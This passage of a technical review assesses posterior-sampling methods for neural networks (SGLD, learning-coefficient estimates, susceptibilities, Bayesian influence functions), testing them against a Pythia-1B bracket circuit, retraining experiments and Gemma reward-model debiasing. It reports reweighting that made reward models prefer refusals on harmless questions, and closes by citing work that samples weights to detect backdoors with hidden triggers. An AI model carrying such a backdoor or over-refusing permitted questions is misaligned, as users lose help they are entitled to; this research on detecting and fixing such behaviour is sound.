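The best evidence for nonlinear networks comes from Furman and Lau, who compared SGLD with MALA on a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units. The two gave nearly identical LLC estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples. MALA has no error from finite steps or random batches, so SGLD's error from these sources must have been small. But both samplers started at the same w* and used the same step size of 10⁻⁵. At γ = 1, a displacement in a flat direction would take about 200,000 steps to fade, so both could have explored too little in the same way. Furman and Lau say the accuracy of LLC estimates on nonlinear networks will remain an open question until mathematicians can calculate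 the true values.

All of these tests also concern the LLC, and as with SGD checkpoints, a correct LLC doesn't guarantee correct susceptibilities or Bayesian influence functions from the same chain.

### Which region the chains cover

Statisticians normally start several chains far apart, so that agreement suggests the chains no longer depend on their starting points. In local sampling, every chain starts at w*, so agreement is much weaker evidence of this. For example, if w* is −1 in the one-weight network with minima at −1 and +1, and nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, no chain would cross the peak between the minima. All the chains would therefore agree, with flat loss traces and an R̂ close to 1. Yet about 80% of the localised posterior lies near +1, because that minimum is much wider and the Gaussian reduces the density there only about sevenfold.

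A perfect sampler would return an LLC of about 0.30 for this network. The stuck chains would return about 0.50, which is the correct value at w*, so they describe the trained network better even though they fail to reach the target distribution.

Something like this may explain why local sampling works as well as it does. Neither the convergence theorems nor Watanabe's theorem applies to Hitchcock and Hoogland's experiments. They regard what determines the chains' "effective support", the region the chains cover in practice, as central to explaining their results.

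Part of the answer can be calculated for an exactly flat direction. The variance of the displacement after t steps is

(1/γ) (1 − e^(−εγt))

or about εt while the chain is short. Such a chain is spread as widely as a fully converged one with a localisation strength of about 1/(εt). With γ = 1, 50,000 steps of size 10⁻⁶ would give the spread of a γ of about 20. An LLC estimate wouldn't reveal this, because flat directions don't affect the loss, but a Bayesian influence function that depends on such a direction would be about 20 times too small. Comparing the chains' weights, or their outputs on unusual inputs, would reveal it. Short random walks from the same starting point typically have an R̂ of about 1.7. Chains should therefore agree on the observable that the researcher wants to report as well as on the loss.

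In a curved valley, running the chain longer can change the estimate as well as make it more precise. Larsson's analysis implies that Langevin samplers drift towards more degenerate points, so a longer chain may reach a region with a lower λ than w* has. Step size and run length then help define the neighbourhood being sampled, much as γ does.

Cai accepts this and treats what a finite chain measures as distinct from both the average over the localised posterior and λ. This is a sensible basis for comparing checkpoints if every chain uses the same settings, including step size and length. Even then, the sampled networks may not behave like the trained one. Ji and colleagues found that they did not in Pythia-1B under standard settings.

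## A test on Pythia-1B against a known circuit

Ji and colleagues compared posterior estimates with a circuit in Pythia-1B that they had first found by intervening on the network. For the estimates, they measured how the network's predictions change as the weights of each component move. Other researchers had already computed such estimates for larger language models, but had no independently known mechanism to check them against.

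### Bracket matching and the circuit behind it

The task is to complete strings of nested brackets, with four types of bracket and up to 16 levels of nesting. Wherever the next token is a closing bracket, the network should predict the one that matches the most recent unmatched opening bracket. A simple algorithm does this with a stack, which is a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top. The researchers therefore know exactly what a network using this algorithm would have to track at each position.

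Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. At the end of training, its top prediction is right at 59.5% of the scored positions. In most of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually a legal continuation too. When only the four closing brackets are compared, it ranks the right one first at 86% of positions.

The network has 144 components: eight attention heads and one MLP (a block that processes each position separately) in each of 16 layers. The researchers identified the circuit without using the loss surface. They ablated every component, then restored components one at a time to an ablated network until it recovered 80% of its original preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one. After further interventions and readings of internal activity, they arrived at a circuit of 26 components in five stages. The first stage encodes the current token, and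 the others update the stack, read the required bracket type, turn it into a closing bracket and shape the final prediction.

In a test on new strings, removing the 24 directions of internal activity that encode the stack from the outputs of the eight components that update it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing 24 random directions instead left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. This is strong evidence that the network uses the stack directions. But the account is incomplete, because the network retained only 76% of its preference for the correct bracket when it was limited to the kinds of information that the circuit is supposed to use.

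The researchers also had 154 checkpoints from a single training run, so they could test whether the loss surface around a component changes at the same time as the component's importance.

### How far the chains travel

A sampled network is only informative about the deployed one if it still behaves like it. Ji and colleagues therefore defined a region of weights around each checkpoint in which the predictions stay nearly the same. They express each displacement as a multiple of the typical (root-mean-square) weight in the same matrix. A displacement is inside the region if it meets four limits:

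- The average divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions is at most 0.02 nats.
- The loss changes by at most 0.1 nats.
- Accuracy changes by at most 2 percentage points.
- No weight matrix moves by more than half its typical weight.

The first three limits must hold both at the scored positions and over all positions. The displacement must also meet the limits when it is scaled down to a half and to a quarter. The exact thresholds are a judgement, but the chains missed them by so much that other reasonable values would have given the same result.

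The researchers ran SGLD with the reference implementation's settings, at γ = 100, for 160 updates. They sampled five single components and the full model at four checkpoints, with two chains for each combination, or 48 chains per setting. No chain ended inside the region at any setting.

| Step size | nβ | Displacement, in typical weights | Divergence from original predictions (nats) | Full model's loss (1.38 at w*) |
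|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 636 | 2.96 | 1.56 | 0.81 |
| 0.00001 | 1,700 | 2.96 | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| 0.0001 | 636 | 6.88 | 3.20 | 3.42 |
| 0.0001 | 1,700 | 6.88 | 3.53 | 7.24 |

The displacements and divergences are medians, and the last column is for the final checkpoint. With the smaller steps, the full model's loss fell below its starting value. Pythia-1B learned from general text, so its weights are not at a minimum of the bracket loss. The chain therefore fine-tuned the model on brackets while the noise scattered its weights. The LLC estimate was negative in at least 21 of the 24 cases, with medians of −172 and −544 at the two temperatures. With the larger steps, the MLPs and the full model diverged.

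The chains were short, but longer ones would have moved further. In a flat direction, 160 updates would give standard deviations of 0.038 and 0.089 for the two step sizes. The measured displacements differ by the same factor of 2.3, which suggests that nearly all the movement was noise that the loss did not constrain. After convergence, the standard deviation in a flat direction would be 0.1, almost eight times the typical weight in these tests. The problem therefore lies in the target distribution as well as the sampler. Preconditioned samplers, which did better on the deep linear networks, would not by themselves narrow the target distribution.

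#### Why a stronger pull leaves only the prior

Raising γ enough to keep the chains inside the region leaves the loss with almost no influence on where the samples go. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights to a twentieth of their typical size takes a γ of about 700,000, and all 48 chains ended inside the region with γ at a million.

The curvature cutoff γ/nβ explains why. If each weight is measured in units of the typical weight in its matrix, a standard deviation of 0.05 corresponds to a γ of 1/0.05², or 400. At nβ = 636, the cutoff is then 0.63. The researchers report curvatures for 21 attention heads at the final checkpoint. In each head, the curvatures of all two million directions add up to 0.16 or less, so even the steepest direction is below the cutoff. The samples are practically Gaussian noise around w*, which can be generated without SGLD.

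### What draws inside the region measure

The losses of such draws are still informative, even though the draws themselves ignore the loss. Ji and colleagues drew Gaussian noise directly for one component at a time, with standard deviation r in units of typical weights, and checked which draws lay inside the region. As their loss, they used the divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions, which has its minimum at w*. They paired every draw with its opposite, so odd powers of r cancel, and the average loss is

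r²A + r⁴B + smaller terms

Here A is half the sum of the component's curvatures, or equivalently half the trace of its Fisher information. B is a quartic coefficient that measures the first departure from a parabola. For the MLP in the third layer at the final checkpoint, A is 0.506 and B is 1.215. At r = 0.1, the quadratic part is about 0.005 nats and the quartic part is about 0.0001 nats, 2.4% of the quadratic part.

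The researchers made this measurement for 33 components, the 26 in the circuit and seven others, at every checkpoint:

| r | Component–checkpoint pairs with every draw inside the region | Median departure from the parabola |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 99.96% | 0.04% |
| 0.1 | 88.5% | 0.65% |
| 0.2 | 52% | 2.5% |
| 0.4 | 18% | 9.8% |

Part of this result would hold for any smooth loss, because such a loss is approximately a parabola close enough to a minimum with some curvature. The informative part is that the predictions usually start to change before the parabola stops fitting the loss. Even at r = 0.4, where most pairs have some draws outside the region, the typical departure from the parabola is below 10%.

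Averaging over random directions is also a poor way to find degenerate ones, because the steep directions dominate the average. The researchers therefore also sampled from the Gaussian posterior that the Fisher information predicts at larger nβ, which avoids the steep directions. The quartic correction was still only about 0.03% of the LLC estimate. But the weights moved by only about 1% of their typical size in this test, so it does not exclude degenerate structure farther out.

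Because the loss is almost quadratic in this region, Ji and colleagues could use the formula for a quadratic loss to calculate the estimate from the curvatures, without sampling, for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. The estimate never levels off as nβr² increases. Around nβr² = 100,000, each tenfold increase multiplies the estimate by about four, and it is still growing at 100 million. The curvatures decline without a gap, so no particular cutoff gives the true λ. Dmitry Vaintrob argued that the singular values of trained networks decline in a similar way.

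### Agreement with ablation

Changing a component's weights should disturb the predictions more if the component matters more to the computation. At the final checkpoint, the researchers estimated each component's LLC with a sampler that accepts or rejects each move, as MALA does. They set r = 0.1 and nβ = 1,000, and every set of chains passed the convergence checks. They ranked the components once by this estimate and once by how much ablating each one changed the predictions. The rank correlation between the two rankings (1 for the same order, 0 for no relation) was 0.64 over all components, 0.51 among the heads and 0.80 among the MLPs.

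This is a fairly good match, but sampling contributed almost nothing to it. The estimates rank the components in nearly the same order as the Fisher trace does, with a correlation of 0.997, and the trace can be calculated at w* alone, without sampling.

The match also depends on the text and on the units in which the weights move:

| Noise added to the weights | Bracket strings | Brackets in natural text |
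|---|---|---|
| In proportion to each matrix's typical weight | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Equal for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

On natural text, the proportional estimate and ablation disagree about the heads, with a correlation of −0.18. That test has only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 for the bracket strings, and the researchers did not identify the circuit on natural text. The choice of units matters a lot on both kinds of text. Equal noise is closer to what standard SGLD adds, so the usual coordinates may do better than the main results suggest. But the two versions differ in both the overall size of the noise and its distribution, and there is no independent reason to trust one ranking over the other. Choosing the one that agrees better with ablation would make the comparison circular.

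#### Changes during training

Ji and colleagues correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints with changes in its ablation effect. They adjusted for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of components, with a median of 0.51.

Most of this correlation comes from a trend that the whole model shares. Replacing a component's own ablation effect with the median effect over all components gave a correlation of 0.50, and replacing it with the effect of another component chosen at random gave 0.26. The trace contains some information about individual components, because its correlation with a component's own ablation effect exceeded the typical correlation with other components' effects in 82% of cases. But the correlations were similar for the 26 circuit components (0.56) and the other 118 (0.49), so a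 changing trace is not a sign that a component belongs to the circuit.

A component's trace can also change because of other components. The traces rose after step 8,000, and the researchers tested mixtures of neighbouring checkpoints to find out why. In the typical component, changes in the input from earlier layers accounted for the whole rise, while changes in the component's own weights would have lowered its trace slightly.

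The count of directions at a very low cutoff (nβr² of a million), which comes closest to what λ is meant to measure, was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own ablation effect, compared with 0.13 for the median effect. But for the circuit components the correlation was only 0.09. The proposed explanation is that these components grew more important by strengthening their effect along directions that the data already constrained. For example, if a component adds sθ to an output with unit variance, and θ is 1, then λ is 1/2 for every nonzero s, while the ablation effect is s²/2. Doubling s quadruples the ablation effect and leaves λ unchanged.

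The researchers scaled a component's output slightly up or down and measured the curvature of the resulting divergence. This curvature closely tracked the ablation effect, with a correlation of 0.97 for changes. The agreement is unsurprising, because ablation is a larger version of the same intervention, scaling the output to zero. Once they adjusted for the curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with ablation.

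#### Components that back each other up

At step 32,000, ablating the eight first-layer heads one at a time lowered the network's preference for the correct bracket by a total of only 0.08, but ablating all eight together lowered it by 2.80. Changes in the sum of the heads' Fisher traces correlated with changes in the sum of their separate ablation effects on predictions (0.71), but not with changes in the effect of joint ablation (0.03). An auditor who measures components separately can therefore miss redundancy among them, whether using posterior estimates or single ablations.

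Sampling all eight heads together at the final checkpoint gave an LLC estimate of 3.90, against 4.14 for the sum of the separate estimates. The quadratic formula predicts a joint estimate below the sum when components constrain one another, but a gap of 6% gives little idea of how much the heads compensate for each other. For pairs of components, a measure of how one component's output changes the network's response to the other's correlated weakly with the interaction between their ablations. The median correlation was about 0.16 for circuit pairs and 0.05 for control pairs.

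All of these comparisons concern how much a component matters, and an ablation effect does not identify what the component computes. In a small further test, Ji and colleagues took eight sampled versions of a late attention head and kept only the part of the change in its output that lies in the three directions encoding the answer. On bracket strings, this part alone changed the predictions about 67% as much as the full change did, compared with 3% to 4% for random sets of 94 directions. The match was much weaker on natural text, and for an MLP with a similar role, the three directions did no better than random sets. Samples can therefore help to show what a component does when they are combined with directions whose meaning interventions have already established.

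### Samples from outside the region

Ji and colleagues also ran a much larger sweep over all components and checkpoints, with nβ at 1.77 and a very weak pull. By the end of these chains, the weights had moved by nearly five times their typical size. At the final checkpoint, the full model's average loss rose from 1.38 to 10.56 nats, close to the 10.83 nats expected from guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens.

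In the full model, the LLC estimates from this sweep mostly reproduce the training curve. If the noise destroys every checkpoint about equally, the sampled loss is roughly constant, and the estimate follows the ordinary loss with its sign flipped. Over all checkpoints, the estimate's correlation with the negative loss was 0.99. After step 2,000, a constant sampled loss explained much less of the variation.

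The study's most puzzling result is that, in the same sweep, the estimates for individual components rose along with the accuracy of a linear readout of early-layer activity. This readout recovers the distance back to the most recent unmatched bracket, and it improves greatly during early training. The estimates' median correlation with its accuracy was 0.75, or 0.46 after adjusting for the loss, the size of the weights and the training step. Neither the Fisher trace nor the ablation effect had a comparable association. So samples that no longer behave like the trained network may still reflect something that the measurements inside the region do not capture.

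This evidence is limited, though. The estimates followed the feature's slow rise but could not show when each step happened, since the adjusted correlation for changes between neighbouring checkpoints was only 0.02. Two quantities that both rise early and then flatten will correlate whatever their causes. Weight size also explains part of the association, because noise of a fixed size disturbs a component less when its weights are larger. A second training run, or a second feature that forms at a different time, would be a much better test.

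### What this means for earlier results on large models

The study covers one model, one training run and one synthetic task that the model performs imperfectly. A second batch of bracket strings gave nearly the same results, but it came from the same generator. The SGLD tests used short chains without preconditioning. Negative estimates are probably less common when researchers sample on general text, because the trained weights are closer to a minimum of the loss on that text. The displacements depend less on the bracket task, since they came mainly from the noise. The study appeared in November 2026, and by early December nobody had published a reply.

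It bears most directly on *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), which estimated LLCs for whole Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They prove that, if the model can represent the true distribution, some code describes n examples with an excess length of about λ log n, where λ is the learning coefficient. Networks with a lower λ should therefore be easier to compress. In their experiments, models with larger LLC estimates tended to be less compressible. For quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits, the relationship was linear over much of training. They treat this as an independent check on LLC estimates for models so large that the true values are unknown.

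The link between the estimates and compressibility is a good check that the estimates measure how well a network tolerates changes to its weights. But quantisation is such a change, so almost any average of the loss over disturbed weights should predict its effect to some degree, whether or not that average is close to λ. The results on Pythia-1B therefore don't undermine the link, but they do make it risky to read the estimates as values of λ, or as evidence of degeneracy beyond what the curvatures already show.

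Gordon and colleagues used a preconditioned sampler for their susceptibility clusters and ran each chain for 5,500 to 20,000 steps. The short chains on Pythia-1B are little evidence of how well that sampler works. But Gordon and colleagues' γ of 300 allows a standard deviation of about 0.06 in flat directions, which is several times the typical weight in the Pythia-1B tests. Their nβ was between 3 and 10, and at 3 a network whose loss is one nat higher is only 20 times less probable. Their samples could therefore include networks that predict quite differently from the trained one. If so, the clusters would still reflect real patterns in text, but there would be less reason to think they describe the trained weights.

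*Patterning in Practice*, at the other extreme, uses a strong pull that limits the spread to roughly a third of the typical weight in those tests. Its samples may well preserve the predictions of Gemma 2 9B, but its susceptibilities may then contain little more than products of gradients at w*.

Readers can partly check a published LLC estimate by dividing it by nβ, which gives the average rise in loss among the samples. For the digit classifier that Lau and colleagues studied, an LLC of about 1,000 at an nβ of 5,500 gives a rise of 0.18 nats, already above the limit of 0.1 that Ji and colleagues set. A small average rise does not show that the predictions stayed the same, because some may improve while others get worse, as happened when the chains fine-tuned Pythia-1B. Researchers could test this directly by reporting how far their samples' predictions diverge from those of the trained network,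 which takes only a few extra evaluations per chain.

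## Whether posterior measurements predict interventions and retraining

A chain's averages may predict the results of experiments even if nobody knows exactly which distribution the chain has sampled. Researchers can test a prediction on w* itself, for example by ablating an attention head, or they can change the training data, train new networks and see whether these differ as predicted. Retraining is the more useful test for a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it gives less direct evidence about a deployed network, because none of the new networks is w*. The developers of the posterior methods ran all the tests below, although outside groups designed most of the methods used for comparison.

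### Interventions on the trained network

In the 3-million-parameter language model that Baker and colleagues studied, susceptibilities separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven. A group that included some of the same researchers had already worked out the roles of these heads, partly by ablating them, so the agreement checks the susceptibilities against the trained network itself. The agreement is unlikely to be luck. The second principal component would divide the heads into two groups in any case, because it is perpendicular to the first, which has nearly equal loadings on every head, and so must have loadings of both signs. But there are 127 ways to divide a layer's eight heads into two groups, and if all were equally likely, the chance of dividing both layers correctly would be about 1 in 16,000.

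Other matches are looser. The third component seems to concern closing brackets, and ablation had linked three of its five positively loaded heads to bracket matching. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) also reports that the induction circuit stands out less clearly without first rescaling each head's susceptibilities to the same mean and spread.

The agreement with ablation disappears for individual tokens. Baker and colleagues set a head's output to zero and recorded how much the loss on each token changed. They did this for two heads, on computer code and mathematics problems, and found negligible correlations between these changes and the tokens' susceptibilities. They take this as reassurance that susceptibilities contain information that ablation does not. But the result also conflicts with their description of a head with a negative susceptibility as "expressing" a token, since removing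 such a head should usually raise the loss on that token.

The test had little chance of succeeding, though, because the first component, which all the heads share, accounts for 95% of the variance in the first layer and 99% in the second. If the effect of ablating a typical head depended only on what is particular to that head, the correlation could be no higher than about 0.2 in the first layer and 0.1 in the second. A fairer test would remove the shared component before comparing. Because that component is so large, when a token has a strongly negative susceptibility for some head, most of that value usually reflects a pattern common to every head in the layer.

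Baker and colleagues also tested whether the susceptibilities were related to the heads' weights. For each head and token, they averaged the direct effects of the head's internal units on the token's score. These averages had almost no relation to the susceptibilities, and the sign of the slope varied from head to head. This result means little, because the average depends on an arbitrary choice of signs. Reversing the signs of the weights into and out of a unit reverses that unit's direct effect but leaves the head's output unchanged.

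Compression is another intervention on w* itself, since researchers compress the same checkpoint that they sample. Urdshals and colleagues found that Pythia models with larger LLC estimates tend to be harder to compress. For quantisation, there is a simple reason to expect this. Rounding the weights to a grid with spacing s gives each one an error with a variance of about s²/12. Near a minimum, the loss then rises on average by about

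(s²/24) × (the sum of the curvatures)

When the cutoff γ/nβ is above all the curvatures, the LLC estimate is also proportional to their sum. The estimate could therefore be closely related to the damage from rounding even without any degeneracy.

With a low cutoff, the two can conflict. In the earlier pair, one network has a single curvature of 100 and the other has three of 0.01. The second has the higher learning coefficient, so it should be harder to compress, but rounding raises the loss of the first over 3,000 times as much. An LLC estimate would show that sampling adds something only if it predicted compressibility better than the sum of the curvatures does.

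### Influence functions against retraining

Influence functions predict how a network would change if its training data changed, so researchers can test them by retraining the network on different data. Retraining it once for each omitted example would take too long, so they use the linear datamodelling score. They train many networks on random subsets of the data and record each network's loss on a test example. They also predict each loss by adding up the influences of the examples in the subset. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual losses.

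*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* reports this score for an image classifier with about 2 million weights, trained on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. The researchers repeated the whole experiment five times and compared four methods:

- The Bayesian influence function, from samples near w*.
- EK-FAC, the approximation to the classical influence function.
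- TRAK, which compresses gradients with random projections and then corrects for their overall spread.
- GradSim, which is just the inner product of two gradients at w*.

The Bayesian influence function and EK-FAC performed about equally well. The Bayesian influence function did slightly better on smaller datasets and slightly worse, within the margin of error, on larger ones. Both consistently outperformed TRAK and GradSim.

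The win over GradSim is important. The localisation in these image experiments was strong enough that the samples might have contributed nothing beyond the gradients at w*, and in that case the Bayesian scores should have been no better than GradSim's. One possible source of the difference is the second term in the expansion of the Bayesian influence function,

−½ tr(H_A C Hᵢ C)

where H_A and Hᵢ are the Hessians of the observable and of the loss on example i, and C is the covariance matrix of the samples. A network that fits an example almost perfectly has a tiny gradient on it at w*, so GradSim gives that example almost no influence. The example's loss still rises and falls across the sampled networks. The sampler itself may also account for part of the difference, since the researchers found that preconditioned versions of SGLD gave better results over a wider range of settings.

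Sampling improves on the simplest gradient method, but it has not beaten EK-FAC, the best classical one. EK-FAC was about five times faster on the image classifier. When the researchers fine-tuned Pythia-14M, the Bayesian influence function did worse than EK-FAC, even with the best settings from a wide search. They attribute this to the difficulty of sampling in language models.

The Bayesian method's main advantage is speed on large models. On the largest Pythia models, it scored 400 training sequences against 18 queries about a hundred times faster than EK-FAC. Retraining models of that size would have taken too much compute, so the comparison covered only time and memory. The method's accuracy on these models is therefore untested.

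In the image benchmark, the researchers trained every network other than w* from scratch. An influence method can therefore score well by capturing what all training runs on the same data have in common, even if it misses what is specific to w*.

### Steering what small networks learn

*Patterning* uses susceptibilities in reverse. Wang and Murfet first decide how the posterior averages should change, and then work out which training examples to reweight. Let χ be a matrix of susceptibilities with one row for each observable and one column for each training example. Leaving out a constant factor, a small change dh in the weights on the examples changes the averages by

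dμ = χ dh

Many choices of dh usually give the same dμ. The smallest is

dh = χᵀ (χχᵀ)⁻¹ dμ

provided that no row of χ is a combination of the others. Suppose there are two observables and three examples, with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), and the aim is to raise the first average by 1 and lower the second by 1. The formula gives dh = (1, −1, 0). It puts more weight on the example that affects only the first observable, less on the one that affects only the second, and leaves alone the one that affects both equally.

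Their first test concerned the induction circuit. They used the second principal component of the susceptibilities to score every training token. Strongly negative scores mostly marked repeated sequences. They then gave tokens with these scores a weight of 0, 1 (normal), 2 or 4, and trained four new models with the same architecture at each weight. Induction heads almost entirely failed to form at a weight of 0, and formed sooner than normal at weights of 2 and 4. The normal models had one or two induction heads, while those with a weight of 4 often had three.

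Wang and Murfet therefore predicted correctly what new networks would learn. But anyone who knows what induction heads do would expect them to disappear when a network gets no credit for predicting repeats, and a simple search of the text could find most of the repeats. The induction experiment is therefore good evidence that susceptibilities pick out the right tokens, but much weaker evidence that finding them requires a posterior. Other experiments in the same paper did use changes made by hand. One collapsed every run of spaces in the training text into a single space, and another turned many closing braces into long runs of braces. In maps of the retrained models' susceptibility vectors, a structure formed by runs of spaces had broken up in the first experiment, and a similar structure had grown for braces in the second.

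#### Choosing between two rules

The outcome of a second experiment is harder to predict by common sense. The experiment uses small transformers that classify strings of parentheses as correctly or incorrectly nested. Li and colleagues, a separate group, had built the training data so that two rules fit it perfectly. One rule checks the nesting, and the other only checks whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses. They had left out every string on which the rules disagree, such as "))((". Some of their trained networks check nesting and others count. Accuracy on the excluded strings is close to 1 for networks that check nesting and close to 0 for networks that count, so it shows which rule a network uses.

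When two solutions have equal loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient λ. Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 of these networks to find strings that would raise λ for one kind of network more than for the other. Two types of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings, which would be correct except for an extra pair of closing parentheses at the end.
- "Almost equal" strings, which have one pair of parentheses too many of either kind and also break the nesting rule for much of their length.

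They generated more strings of each type, added them to the training data, and trained 100 new networks on each dataset.

| Training data | Intended effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Average accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | 0.310 |
| More almost nested strings | Higher for nesting networks | Higher for nesting networks, with little change for counting networks | 0.004 |
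| More almost equal strings | Higher for counting networks | Lower for all networks, and most of all for nesting networks | 0.497 |

Both datasets made networks more likely to learn the intended rule. With almost nested strings, all 100 networks learned to count, and λ had changed as planned. With almost equal strings, the proportion of nesting networks rose, but λ fell instead of rising as planned. The researchers suggest that the change to the data was too large for a linear formula. The gap in λ between the two kinds of network still changed in the intended direction, so λ predicted the outcome better than the susceptibilities predicted λ.

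The result also has an explanation that doesn't involve λ. An almost nested string breaks the nesting rule only at the very end, so the total count is the easiest way to reject it. An almost equal string nearly passes the count but conspicuously breaks the nesting rule. Each dataset therefore trains networks more on one of the two rules. Although this is easy to see in hindsight, the susceptibilities were useful for finding the strings. But the experiment doesn't clearly support the Bayesian explanation over this more ordinary one.

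Wang and Murfet acknowledge that their reasoning assumes SGD finds the solutions the posterior favours, and they count their results as further evidence for this. But the proportions in which SGD found each rule suggest otherwise. With n training examples, a difference of 1 in λ favours the simpler rule by a factor of roughly n, so nearly all posterior draws would use the same rule unless the two values of λ were almost equal. SGD produced both rules from the original data, and again after the researchers added almost equal strings. Differences in λ may predict which way training will shift without predicting how often each solution will appear.

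### Debiasing a reward model

*Patterning in Practice* applies the same method to the Gemma 2 9B reward model that prefers long and heavily formatted responses. The three observables are the model's average losses on the Easy, Normal and Hard parts of the RM-Bench benchmark. In the Easy part the better response has the fancier style, in the Normal part the styles match, and in the Hard part the worse response has the fancier style. The researchers estimated how each of 74,508 training pairs would affect these losses, computed a weight for every pair, and trained new reward models on the reweighted data. About 5% of the weights were negative, and the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs.

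They also tried a more detailed target, with separate losses for five kinds of question. The table shows accuracy averaged over five training seeds, with RewardBench 2 as a separate benchmark.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted, 3 observables | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted, 15 observables | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 73.1% |

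With three observables, accuracy on Hard rose by 14.2 percentage points. The gap between Easy and Hard shrank from 45 points to 17, but half of that came from lower accuracy on Easy, and overall accuracy barely changed. Hard accuracy rose by 36 points on chat questions but only 0.3 on programming questions. The more detailed target gave a smaller gain on Hard and raised overall RM-Bench accuracy by 1.7 points, but it lowered the RewardBench 2 score more.

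The results confirm only the direction of the prediction. Taken literally, the linear formula predicts that this reweighting will raise the average Easy loss by about 2 and lower the Hard loss by about 2. Random guessing gives a loss of only 0.69, and a loss can't fall by 2 unless it starts above 2. The formula also predicted a lower loss on Normal, where accuracy fell slightly. The researchers accept that they were far outside the range where a linear formula should hold, and use it to predict a direction. They chose the reweighting strength by trying several values and looking at both benchmarks, so neither is a fully independent test.

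#### Tracing a side effect to its cause

Performance fell most on harmless questions that sound alarming, which the model should answer rather than refuse. On the Easy version of these questions, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. The researchers suspected that the drop was linked to 2,112 training pairs in which people preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the whole dataset. Over a quarter had negative weights, which taught the model to prefer the refusal.

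To test this, the researchers set the weights of those pairs back to 1 and trained again. Accuracy then fell by 13.3 points instead of 44.1, and the gain on Hard remained. This is some of the best evidence in the paper, because they made a specific prediction that could have failed. It confirms an explanation of how the new weights affected the new models, but provides little evidence about how the original reward model computed its scores.

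#### Simpler ways to get the same weights

Some of the effect could come from response length. The weights correlate at −0.23 with how much longer the preferred response is, which accounts for only about 5% of their variance. The researchers trained one model with weights based only on length. It gained 30.0 points on Hard but lost 41.3 on Easy and 9.4 on RewardBench 2. They describe this result as far worse than patterning, but they did not tune the length-based weights, which were much too strong.

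In the matching run, patterning gained 12.2 points on Hard, and lost 13.6 on Easy and 1.5 on RewardBench 2. A rough adjustment is to assume that the effects of the length-based weights shrink in proportion. With the same gain on Hard, those weights would lose 16.8 points on Easy and 3.8 on RewardBench 2. Patterning would still be better, but by much less than the direct comparison suggests.

The researchers left out a more important comparison, with weights based on gradients at w*. With a cutoff of 167, their susceptibilities may be close to inner products of gradients, which would need only one gradient for each training pair and one for each part of the benchmark, whereas the sampling took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips. Sampling beat plain gradients on the image benchmark, so it might help here too, but that experiment used a far smaller network and a weaker pull towards w*. The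 comparison looks feasible, since other groups have applied classical influence functions to reward models to detect biased labels and to prune training data.

SteerRM, developed by Sun and colleagues, also reduces this bias, but without retraining. It finds internal features associated with formatting and suppresses them while the model runs. Its largest reported gain on Hard is 13.2 points, on a different reward model. Because SteerRM leaves the trained weights unchanged, its success is more direct evidence about how a particular network computes its scores.

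### Transfer between models

The researchers then used the weights they had computed on Gemma 2 9B to train three other models, without new sampling. The table shows the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, for the target with three observables.

| Model trained on the reweighted data | Hard | Easy | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | +16.0 | −17.7 | −3.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +14.2 | −14.0 | −1.4 |
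| Gemma 2 27B | +13.6 | −16.0 | −2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +2.8 | −2.1 | −0.6 |

Transfer within the Gemma family supports the method, because weights that were mostly sampling noise would be unlikely to produce such similar effects in three models of very different sizes. It also reduces the amount of sampling needed, because a developer can sample from one model and reuse the result.

But the same result weakens the case that the weights describe the network they came from. Each training pair's weight can be treated as the sum of a part that would be the same for any similar model and a part specific to w*. Only the shared part can help the 2B model, for which the specific part is noise. Since the 2B model gained at least as much on Hard as the 9B models did, the specific part seems to contribute little to the gain. The 9B result doesn't test the specific part either, because it comes from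 newly trained 9B models rather than a modified w*. The weights probably capture mostly facts about the training pairs, such as which ones reward length, and how Gemma models tend to respond to them.

The Llama result shows that the data are only part of the explanation. Llama 3.1 8B trained on the same pairs and started with nearly the same bias, scoring 86.2% on Easy and 46.6% on Hard. If the weights described only the data, Llama should have responded about as strongly as the others, but its gain was less than twice its standard error. The learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference. Llama's rate was five times the 9B model's, but the 2B model responded fully at four times the 9B model's rate. The Gemma models presumably share something that Llama lacks, perhaps in their architecture or earlier training.

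Two further experiments would help to separate these possibilities. One is to compute weights on Llama itself and test whether they work better there than the borrowed ones. The other is to compute weights from several 9B reward models trained with different seeds. If these weights were nearly identical, they would contain almost no information specific to any one model.

Transfer also occurs without posterior sampling. Rosser and colleagues (2026) made small edits to training documents with EK-FAC to change a model's behaviour, and *Patterning in Practice* notes that the edits transferred to other architectures. This suggests that methods for choosing training data, whether they use posterior samples or classical influence functions, can work well by measuring what many networks have in common.

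## What an audit of a trained model can conclude

An auditor, unlike a developer choosing training data, has to reach a conclusion about one set of weights, w*, which someone else may have trained on unknown data. The closest published work to such an audit is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which samples weights near w* to look for backdoors. These are hidden behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a checkerboard pattern added to a photograph.

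### Comparing new inputs with trusted ones

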